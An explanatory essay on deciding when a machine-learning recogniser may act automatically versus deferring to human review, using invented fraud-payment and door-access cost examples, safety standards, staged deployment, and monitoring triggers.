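Researchers still define optimal rejection by Chow's rule, for example in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025). But the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. In its simplest form, the rule also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful and gives each declined case a fixed penalty, as if declining settled it. At a bank, releasing a fraudulent payment costs far more than refusing an honest one, and the clerk who takes over the declined cases also makes mistakes.

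### Four ways to handle a payment

Suppose a recogniser proposes to release a £10,000 transfer, and q is the chance that the transfer is fraudulent. If it is, the bank loses the full amount. A clerk's review costs £5 and catches 80% of wrong releases. All the figures in this example are invented. Review pays for itself if:

q × 0.8 × £10,000 > £5

This is true whenever q is above 1 in 1,600. If the clerk caught every fraud, the threshold would be 1 in 2,000, which is Chow's rule with c = 5/10,000. If she mostly followed the score and caught only 20%, it would be 1 in 400, and the bank would lose money by reviewing any payment with a lower risk.

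The £5 leaves out some of the costs of review. Suppose the wait costs the customer £1, and the clerk wrongly refuses 2% of honest payments at a cost of £50 each, or about £1 per payment on average. A review then really costs about £7. The bank could also hold the payment for a few hours without looking at it. Suppose this costs the customer £1 in delay, and in 25% of frauds somebody notices in time to cancel. The average loss from each option is then:

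| Option | Average loss | With these figures |
|---|---|---|
| Release automatically | q × L | £10,000 × q |
| Hold, then release | h + q × (1 − k) × L | £1 + £7,500 × q |
| Ask a clerk | v + (1 − q) × o × R + q × (1 − d) × L | about £7 + £2,000 × q |
| Refuse | (1 − q) × R | £50 × (1 − q) |

L is the loss from a wrong release, and R is the loss from a wrong refusal. The hold costs h and reveals a share k of the frauds. The review costs v, including the cost of the wait, and the clerk catches a share d of the frauds but wrongly refuses a share o of the honest payments.

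The cheapest option depends on the risk:

| Chance of fraud | Release | Hold | Clerk | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £1.00 | £1.75 | £7.20 | £50.00 | Release |
| 1 in 1,500 | £6.67 | £6.00 | £8.33 | £49.97 | Hold |
| 1 in 200 | £50.00 | £38.50 | £17.00 | £49.75 | Clerk |
| 1 in 20 | £500.00 | £376.00 | £106.95 | £47.50 | Refuse |

The bank should release the payment automatically if the risk of fraud is below 1 in 2,500, hold it if the risk is between that and about 1 in 920, send it to a clerk if the risk is higher but no more than about 1 in 48, and refuse it above that. The threshold for review has moved from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 920, partly because review costs more than £5 and partly because a hold catches some of the same frauds more cheaply. A hold is worthless when nobody is likely to notice the fraud before the hold ends, as with most investment scams.

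At a risk of 1 in 200, a hold is the best default when the clerks are unavailable. It costs £38.50 on average, compared with about £50 for either releasing or refusing the payment. A review costs £17 on average, so if the clerks are away 2% of the time, using a hold in their absence raises the average loss by only about 43p per payment.

If the recogniser is down, the bank can't estimate q for each payment and has to use the average for that type of payment.

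### Entering and leaving a building

At a door, either mistake can injure someone. The comparison for choosing between failing open and failing closed also works for one person at a time, if p is the chance, given the recogniser's score, that this person should not pass. With L as the loss from wrongly opening the door and R as the loss from wrongly keeping it shut, the door should open if:

p < R / (L + R)

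In another invented example, an intruder costs the occupants £20,000 on average, and a thief who gets out with a laptop costs £1,000. A wrong refusal normally wastes £2 of someone's time. But an employee locked out on a freezing night, or while running from an attacker, might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury. If the owner values preventing that injury at £2 million, the risk adds £200 to the expected cost of the refusal. In a fire, a refusal at the exit might have a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone, which adds £200,000 if the owner also values preventing a death at £2 million.

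| Situation | Loss from wrongly opening | Loss from wrongly staying shut | Open if the chance of a wrong person is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering by day | £20,000 | £2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Entering on a dangerous night | £20,000 | £202 | 1 in 100 |
| Leaving on an ordinary day | £1,000 | £2 | 1 in 500 |
| Leaving during a fire | £1,000 | £200,002 | 99.5% |

The risk of injury makes it reasonable to open the entrance a hundred times more readily at night. An unlocked outer lobby with a telephone might be a better solution, because someone in danger could shelter there. This would bring the cost of a refusal back towards £2 without letting strangers into the offices.

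At the exit, a threshold based on the average cost over all days is unsafe in a fire. If one departure in 100,000 happens during a fire, a wrong refusal costs only £4 on average, and the door would stay shut for anyone with more than a 1 in 250 chance of being a thief. That threshold is defensible on an ordinary day, but in a fire it could trap anyone the recogniser rated as slightly suspicious. The recogniser can't detect a fire, and smoke would make its scores worse. A mechanical lever on the inside would let people out regardless of their scores. A few laptops would be stolen as a result, but fire-safety law generally requires something like it.

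The recogniser can still alert a guard when it flags someone at the exit. The International Building Code also allows a delayed exit lock in some buildings with sprinklers or fire detection. This hold keeps the door shut for 15 seconds after someone pushes it, which gives a guard time to arrive, but the lock must release at once if the fire alarm sounds or the power fails.

### Tiny probabilities and chosen inputs

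The recogniser should release the £10,000 payment without a £5 review only if the probability that the payment is honest is above 99.94%, which means a fraud risk below about 1 in 1,600. Few recognisers give scores that accurate. Most of the classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested had calibration errors of 4% to 10%, and an error of even one percentage point is 16 times the 1 in 1,600 limit. Much smaller errors can also be expensive. If the recogniser's score implies a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the score is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the average loss per automatic release is £10 instead of £1. At 2,000 releases an hour, the bank loses an extra £18,000 an hour.

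One way around this is to test different thresholds on past payments, without treating the score as a probability. The bank adds up what each threshold would have cost and keeps the cheapest. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes methods of this type and cites research in which they did better than Chow's rule on real data. These methods still require future payments to resemble past ones.

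The most cautious thresholds can also depend on very little data. In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) averaged a network's scores over its correct answers for each label, then measured how far its wrong answers were from that average. They set the limit for accepting an answer at the distance of the closest wrong one. Each label's limit therefore depends on a single unusual example, and a later error may fall within it. They tested the method only on handwritten digits and small photographs of animals and vehicles.

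Attackers cause a different problem because they can raise the risk without changing the score. Suppose the bank automatically releases 10,000 payments a day of £10,000 each, and one of them is fraudulent. A criminal then finds a type of fraudulent payment that scores just as well and sends 50 the next day. The risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200, which is high enough that the bank should review these payments, but the scores are no worse than before. The day's loss rises from £10,000 to £510,000. A stricter threshold would help only until the criminal found another type of payment that passed.

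This kind of search may not require access to the bank's own model. India's edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems, notes that inputs designed to mislead one model often mislead others too (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). It also cites research in which stickers on physical objects caused a model to misread them.

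Sending more cases to people gives attackers another target. In some tests by Lorenz and colleagues, corrupting only 1% of the training data made a model decline most cases.

### Why a hard limit is safer

A limit on the action caps the loss no matter how wrong the score is. If the bank lets the recogniser release no more than £500 at a time, the 51 frauds cost at most £25,500 instead of £510,000.

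The limit also makes the scores easier to use. With £500 at stake, a £5 review pays for itself only if the chance of fraud is above 1 in 80. Among 10,000 payments at that level of risk, the bank would expect about 125 frauds, enough to check whether the scores are roughly right, but at a risk of 1 in 1,600 it would expect only about six. A finer threshold makes the scores harder to use, because the decision then depends on even smaller differences between them.

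A limit delays honest customers and tempts criminals to split their payments. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that a simple limit can also restrict a learned component so much that the system does only what the limit would do alone. A £1 limit, for example, would send almost every payment to a hold or a review. A reasonable limit is an amount the bank could afford to lose on every automatic release until someone stopped the fault. That total loss is the blast radius with the share of wrong actions set at 100%.

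### When asking a person takes too long

Sometimes harm happens before a person can respond. A car travelling at 70 km/h covers about 19 metres a second. If its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 24 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 29 metres before braking, so if an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, she will hit it at almost full speed. An automatic system that reacts in 0.2 seconds would stop the car after about 28 metres. If the system had to ask the driver to approve the braking, her answer would come too late to prevent any of the harm.

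Automatic emergency braking is a good case for automatic action, and its benefit has been measured. Jessica Cicchino (2017) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without the technology. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often than cars with neither feature. For cars that could also brake by themselves, the reduction was 50%. The difference roughly measures what automatic action adds to advice.

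The comparison was not a randomised trial, and people who choose safety features may drive more carefully. But a 2025 study by PARTS, a partnership between American carmakers and the government, found a similar reduction of 49% in cars from model years 2015 to 2023. The reduction was much smaller, at 9%, for the crashes with pedestrians and cyclists that PARTS examined. Many older systems relied heavily on radar and hand-written rules, so not all of the benefit comes from learned recognisers.

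The cars also brake when nothing is there. In February 2022 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. Complaints are a poor measure of the true rate, since many drivers never report a brief, harmless stop. Still, a false activation usually does far less harm than failing to brake for a pedestrian, so it makes sense to accept several false activations to prevent one serious crash.

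This works partly because the system has little authority. It typically brakes only in the last moments before a likely crash, and the driver can usually override it by steering or accelerating. NHTSA's 2024 rule for new cars includes two tests for false activation, in which the car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. The system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking, about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, to the driver's own braking in either test.

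A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows the danger of disabling a separate safety system in favour of a more ambitious one. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes how an experimental Uber vehicle hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in braking system, and its own system braked only a fraction of a second before impact. The Volvo system might not have prevented the crash, but it would have provided a separate check.

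A human override can do harm too. The technical report gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down for black ice. The driver cannot see the ice or tell why the car has slowed down, so she takes control and drives faster. An owner who adds an override should therefore count the correct actions it will cancel as well as the errors it will stop.

### When there are too many cases to review

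Fraud screening can require inline control simply because there are too many payments for people to review. At £5 per review, checking a million payments would cost £5 million every day, and reviewers would spend most of their time approving honest purchases.

Banks and other payment firms often use a recogniser to choose which cases people review. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes this arrangement for detecting fraudulent applications. Developers train the recogniser, called an alert model, on three months of past cases and check it on the fourth. It then flags a limited share of new applications for human experts. The recogniser controls the outcome of every application it does not flag, because no person reviews those.

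Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a fraud detector works. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a program that approves every payment is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud. The bank has to compare the cost of missed frauds with the cost of wrongly refused payments instead.

With limited staff, the bank should first review the payments where a review saves the most on average, even if other payments are more likely to be fraudulent. If a clerk catches 80% of frauds, reviewing a £20 payment with a 10% chance of fraud saves £1.60 on average, while reviewing a £10,000 payment with a 0.5% chance saves £40. Only the larger payment is worth reviewing if a review costs £5. If the clerks can't do every worthwhile review, the bank should limit or hold some of the payments they don't get to.

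The small payments that pass without review can still add up to a large loss, so the bank needs a limit on their daily total. It should also have the clerks review a small random sample of them. Otherwise it will learn about missed frauds only from customers who notice and complain.

### The usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 provides a more formal way to describe how much control an AI component has. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment such as an emergency shutdown system working correctly. It suggests six usage levels, based on whether the AI is part of a safety function and whether the system can make decisions automatically. The table gives examples of these levels for an emergency exit.

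| Level | How the system uses AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where automatic decisions using AI are possible | A recogniser decides whether the emergency lock releases |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but with no automatic decisions using AI | A model looks for signs of wear in the lock and reports them |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | Engineers use a model to help design the release logic |
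| B2 | Only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Engineers use a model to help design a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | A model warns staff of crowding, so people need the emergency release less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A recogniser sends notes to a guard, and a mechanical lever opens the door |

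The report combines these levels with three classes of technology. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep-learning models usually belong in Class II or III. The report lists no known way to reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. At level D, existing safety methods are enough for all three classes. Moving a recogniser out of the safety function can therefore solve a problem that improving the recogniser might not.

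An advisory recogniser does not automatically qualify for level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a model designed to help operators when hydrogen leaks while a ship is refuelling. The model forecasts how the gas will spread and shows operators how uncertain the forecast is. A separate shutdown system without AI stops the refuelling if the gas reaches a flammable concentration.

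Level C seems a better fit for Flehmig and colleagues' model than the level D they give it. They chose level D because a wrong forecast cannot stop the shutdown system from working. But the forecast is meant to help operators act early and avoid a shutdown, and the technical report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The design is still sensible, since the shutdown will work even if operators wait because of a reassuring forecast. However, the model and the shutdown system use the same sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. The model has not yet run on a ship. Flehmig and colleagues tested it on data from hydrogen releases in a rectangular channel.

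The usage levels apply to electrical and electronic safety equipment, so they cover a payment system only by analogy. They are guidance, not requirements, but Ladkin points out that courts and other organisations may treat such a document as evidence of good professional practice. He also argues that the document's description of AI does not fit adaptive control, in which a network continually adjusts the commands to a machine. His example is an experimental NASA aircraft whose network helped the pilot keep control after damage.

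A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Part 1 will contain requirements, including some for non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI (German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). Part 2 will give guidance (British standards body BSI, *Artificial intelligence*). Part 3 will give examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC project record, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October 2026, so owners cannot yet rely on its requirements.

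### Questions for choosing a placement

An owner can work through these questions in order for each action, answering separately for entering and leaving, or for small and large payments.

1. **Must the action be possible without the recogniser, by law or to prevent serious injury?** If so, keep the recogniser beside it. An emergency exit needs a mechanical release, and the recogniser can at most alert a guard.
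2. **What would it cost if every automatic action were wrong until someone stopped the fault?** Set a hard limit that keeps this loss bearable. If no practical limit does, let a person or an independent rule decide.
3. **Would a person or a simple rule respond too late to prevent the harm?** If so, automatic action may be justified, provided that its false activations do less harm than waiting. Give it only the authority it needs, as with emergency braking, and go to question 6.
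4. **Would a delay reveal enough errors to justify its cost?** If so, use a hold, and make sure that someone can cancel the action before it ends.
5. **Does a reviewer have time and information that the recogniser lacks?** If so, send her the cases where the expected saving is greater than the full cost of a review. If there are too many, start with the largest savings.
6. **Are the scores reliable at the level where the decision changes?** If the owner cannot check this on real cases, lower the limit on the action until the decision no longer depends on tiny probabilities, or use a fixed rule for the whole category.
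7. **Can someone gain by choosing what the recogniser sees?** If so, assume that some harmful cases will score well. Add a limit on the total, check a random sample and require evidence that the attacker cannot easily fake, such as a badge.
8. **Does the action have a safe default and a tested fallback for when the recogniser, the reviewer or the network is unavailable?** If not, keep the recogniser beside the action until it does. If so, the recogniser can act automatically within the limit on any case that does not need a hold or a review.

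## Evidence needed before a recogniser is given control

An owner can answer some of those questions, such as whether the scores are reliable, only by seeing how the recogniser performs on live cases. But giving it control to find out would expose people to the errors the owner is trying to measure. The usual solution is to run the recogniser without authority at first, then extend its authority in stages.

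### From shadow running to wider control

In shadow running, the recogniser scores live cases and the owner records its answers without acting on them. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual first step in deployment. A staged release, also called a canary release, can follow.

| Stage | What the recogniser does | What the owner records | What justifies the next stage |
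|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Scores each case while the existing process decides | Inputs, scores, response times, missing data and, later, true outcomes | Few enough errors among cases with known outcomes, and no more alerts than staff can handle |
| Advice | Shows its answer to a guard or clerk | Decisions before and after seeing the answer, overrides and the reasons for them | Better decisions than without the recogniser, and reviewers who still catch its errors |
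| Small or reversible actions | Releases small payments to familiar payees, or opens an outer lobby | Losses, complaints, cancellations and results of random checks | Enough checked actions, bearable losses and a successful fallback drill |
| Wider control | Acts alone up to a hard limit | All of the above, plus changes in the inputs | Nothing further, but it keeps control only while the results stay within set limits |

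Shadow running, where a model runs on new patients without showing doctors its answers, can reveal faults that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a swollen kidney in an infant is due to a blockage. The chance that it scored a random infant with a blockage above a random infant without one was 0.90 in earlier tests, but fell to 0.50 in shadow running, no better than tossing a coin. The patients' ages and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected these and other problems, the figure rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

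The stored data can also be misleading. *DEPLOYR* warns that developers sometimes choose test cases using facts nobody knows when the decision is made. A bank would make this mistake if it left out every transfer that a customer later disputed.

Timing faults may appear only in live operation. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, in experiments on robot software updates, isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults and shadow running found the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every fault that involved unstable retries.

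The length of a shadow run should depend on how soon the true outcomes arrive. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that a children's hospital ran a model that predicts length of stay on 1,052 admissions over the first six months of 2024. The hospital learns the actual length of stay when the child goes home. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes three to six months of shadow running beside the existing rules to count the extra crimes detected and the extra alerts, but many scams would still be unreported by then.

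Shadow running can't show how people will use a recogniser's answers. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* therefore recommends a pilot that records whether clinicians understand the output, why they override it and whether it changes their decisions as intended. A bank could run a similar pilot with its clerks before letting the recogniser release money.

*SECUREVENT* (2026) suggests matching the first automatic actions to the recogniser's confidence, with an alert at low confidence and automatic blocking at high confidence. This is a weak safeguard against confident errors, so it is safer to start with actions that are small or easy to undo, whatever the confidence score.

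### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system asks a patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It does much more than a face recogniser, but its final choice is like a bank's choice between releasing a payment and sending it to a clerk.

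Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor checks it afterwards.
3. After that, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

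The system can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one. Each month, Doctronic reports how many requests the system accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. From the second phase, it must also track how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor.

After five months the pilot was still in its first phase. TechTarget reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28%, and doctors agreed with 69% of those referrals. At those rates, doctors would disagree with about 65 renewals and 87 referrals in every 1,000 requests. Without the doctors' check, those 65 renewals would go to a pharmacy.

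Doctors sometimes disagree with the system when it has made no error. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a first or second doctor found 97% of the renewals appropriate. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it can only raise this figure. The sample was also small, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, but they had already seen its recommendation, so automation bias may have raised the agreement. The state has since started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the pilot.

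An earlier update from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits because it had left most of the work of measuring them to later phases.

The state medical board recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce declined in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, but said the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The benchmarks in the pilot agreement specify what to measure, such as the rate of agreement, but set no pass mark. Setting one in advance would make it harder to justify proceeding with the pilot after a disappointing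 result.

### The rule of three

Suppose the doctors had found no serious errors among the first 250 patients. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a rare error may simply not have occurred yet. If each case has an independent chance p of an error, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

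(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, no errors in 250 patients would support an error rate below 1.2%, and no errors in all 1,250 patients in the first two phases would support a rate below 0.24%. In the earlier example, a £10,000 payment could skip a £5 review only if the error rate was below 1 in 1,600, and 0.24% is still almost four times that limit.

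Each error found increases the number of cases needed:

| Errors found | Cases needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,600 | Cases needed to support a rate below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 7,600 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 10,100 | 6.3 million |

A good recogniser can easily fail the shortest test, which requires 4,800 cases without an error. If its true error rate is 1 in 3,200, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. The owner should therefore plan for a longer test. Stopping as soon as the results look good would make the recogniser seem safer than it is.

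The cases also have to suit the error being measured. To estimate how many frauds it would release, the bank needs 4,800 payments that the recogniser would have released, and the outcome of each. At the staff entrance, 1,000 employees produce 4,800 entries in five days, but testing for false accepts takes thousands of different people who aren't enrolled. The employees' entries are also a poor test of false rejects, because the same people return each morning.

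Even three million cases without an error would be evidence of a low error rate only for similar cases. A test at the door in June does not cover scarves and dark mornings in December. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a train's obstacle detector that is 99.99% accurate on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. If only one case in 100,000 involved a wheelchair user, a test of 4,800 cases would probably include none.

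Errors are no longer independent when someone attacks the recogniser deliberately. A criminal repeats whatever passes, so the error rate on his payments may be close to 100%. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that a model with 99.99% accuracy in testing can be wrong most of the time under attack. The bank can hire people to attack the recogniser before criminals do. This may expose weaknesses but can't prove that none remain, so the hard limit on the action still has to contain the loss.

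### When nobody learns the true outcome

The rule of three is applied only to errors that somebody finds, so a record can look clean because errors are missing from it. If a bank refuses a payment, it never sees whether a fraud would have followed. If the face recogniser admits an intruder who takes nothing, the error may go unreported.

A bank can correct for this if it knows what share of errors it finds. If customers report 80% of frauds within six months, a clean record has to cover 6,000 payments (4,800/0.8). If they report half, it has to cover 9,600. But the bank rarely knows the share, and reported frauds may differ from unreported ones. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, bases its fraud rate on cases that the refund process accepted. It acknowledges that unreported and rejected cases may differ in size, type and delay.

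During shadow running, the bank can learn what happens to transfers the recogniser would have refused. Suppose the existing rule released 500 such transfers. Six months later, the bank can see that 100 of them led to a fraud report and 400 did not. Once the recogniser has control, it refuses such transfers, so the bank can no longer see which would have led to a fraud report. The bank should therefore collect as many of these outcomes as it can before handing over control.

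During a shadow run, the existing process can still affect the outcomes used to judge the model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow run in which a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022. Within a year, 22 of them had used homelessness services. But 12 people on the list received rental assistance through the existing process, which may have kept some of them in their homes. The model was therefore right about at least 22 people and perhaps as many as 34, so counting only the 22 could understate its accuracy.

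After the handover, the bank can audit the recogniser by releasing a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise refuse. If the bank released 100 such payments in a month, none above £200, and 20 turned out to be fraudulent, the audit would cost up to £4,000. The bank could then estimate that between 13% and 29% of refused small payments are fraudulent. It would learn nothing about large payments, which are too expensive to test this way. The bank should bear the losses itself, since the customers did not agree to take the risk.

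Calling 100 customers whose payments the recogniser refused would cost about £500 at £5 a call. Calling works well for stolen cards, because the cardholder knows whether she made the purchase, but badly for scams, because a deceived customer will say the payment is genuine.

A building's owner can send in testers who are not enrolled and have a guard compare a random sample of entries with camera footage and shift records, since she can't reasonably admit random strangers. At two minutes per entry, checking 4,800 entries takes 160 hours. Direct checks can rarely support a limit of 1 in a million, because checking three million payments at £5 each would cost £15 million.

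Delayed checks take less work, because the bank only has to record each decision and wait for the fraud reports. In a test on payment data, *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) found that 78% of the payments made by organised fraud rings took place before any institution had confirmed that the ring existed. The share rose to 89% when confirmation took seven days longer. Delayed checks can therefore show how well the recogniser worked months ago, but they usually come too late to stop the fraud they reveal.

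### When to take control away

Because true outcomes arrive late, the owner also needs faster warnings. Before the handover, she should choose these warnings, the response to each, and a person with the authority to order that response. The figures in this table are invented.

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Change in inputs | Transfers to new payees rise from 5% to 9% of the total | Lower the payment limit and check a larger random sample |
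| Missing inputs | The payment-history database stops responding | Switch to the fixed rule at once |
| More overrides | Clerks overrule the recogniser 20 times a week instead of 10 | Return to advice until someone finds the cause |
| Missing outcomes | Fraud reports stop reaching the monitoring team | Stop any expansion, and return to advice if the reports do not resume |
| Failed fallback drill | The badge reader can't clear the morning queue | Withdraw control of the door until the fallback passes |
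| Serious error | The recogniser admits a tester posing as an employee | Require a badge while staff investigate |

A trigger has to allow for chance. If clerks normally overrule the recogniser about ten times a week, chance alone would produce 20 or more in a week about once every five or six years, so 20 is a reasonable limit. A limit of 12 would raise an alarm in roughly three weeks out of ten, and staff would soon ignore it. A sharp fall in overrides also deserves attention, because the clerks may have stopped checking.

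*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* recommends moving the threshold regularly so that the share of false alarms stays constant as payments change. This can hide a change in the fraud itself, because the number of alerts may stay steady even if the type of fraud changes completely. A bank that does this should monitor the threshold and investigate if it moves unusually far.

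Changes in fraud also affect honest customers. In some of *PixSim*'s simulations, the recogniser wrongly blocked 5% to 14% more payments because it had learned from an earlier mix of frauds.

A recogniser whose control is withdrawn can return to an earlier stage instead of being switched off. A clerk or a fixed rule then decides, while the recogniser can keep recording its answers so that the owner can test a repair. Ordinary code should make any urgent switch to an earlier stage, as with the thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems.

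Owners will find little agreed guidance on where to set these limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that 84% of the frameworks in one review covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. It also found that thresholds for action and the frequency of reviews were often unclear. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations retire models in practice. These findings come from healthcare, which has studied the question more closely than most fields.

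### Testing again after an update

A clean record is evidence only about the version that produced it. A new version can have the same error rate but make different errors, such as failing to recognise employees whom the old one always recognised. The owner therefore has to repeat the tests whose results the update could affect.

An easy first step is to run stored cases through the old and new versions of the recogniser and have staff examine the ones on which they disagree. A bank, though, has no outcomes for payments that the old version refused, so it can't tell whether the new version is right to release them. For the first few months, it could hold any payment that the new version would release and the old one would refuse, or send it to a clerk.

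The new version then needs shadow running, followed by a staged release like the one for configuration changes. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested such a release in simulation. By default, the new model handles 20% of cases until enough of them have known outcomes. It then handles all cases, while the old model stays ready to take over and keeps scoring each case for comparison. If outcomes stop arriving during the first step, the system returns to the old model and alerts staff. A bank would also need random audits, because victims report investment scams so late.

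How much testing to repeat depends on the change. A new threshold may need only a test on stored cases and a short trial on small payments. A new camera changes the images, so the face recogniser should go back to shadow running. A redesigned screen for the guard leaves the scores unchanged but could affect how she uses them, so the owner should repeat the advice stage. A fallback drill remains valid if the update does not change the fallback or anything the fallback shares with the recogniser.

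*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* lists changes to instructions, information sources, interfaces and permissions among the reasons for a hospital to consider retesting. The owner can retest only if she knows about the change, and a supplier that runs the model in the cloud may update it without telling her. Her contract should require notice of every update and let her keep the old version until the new one has passed testing.
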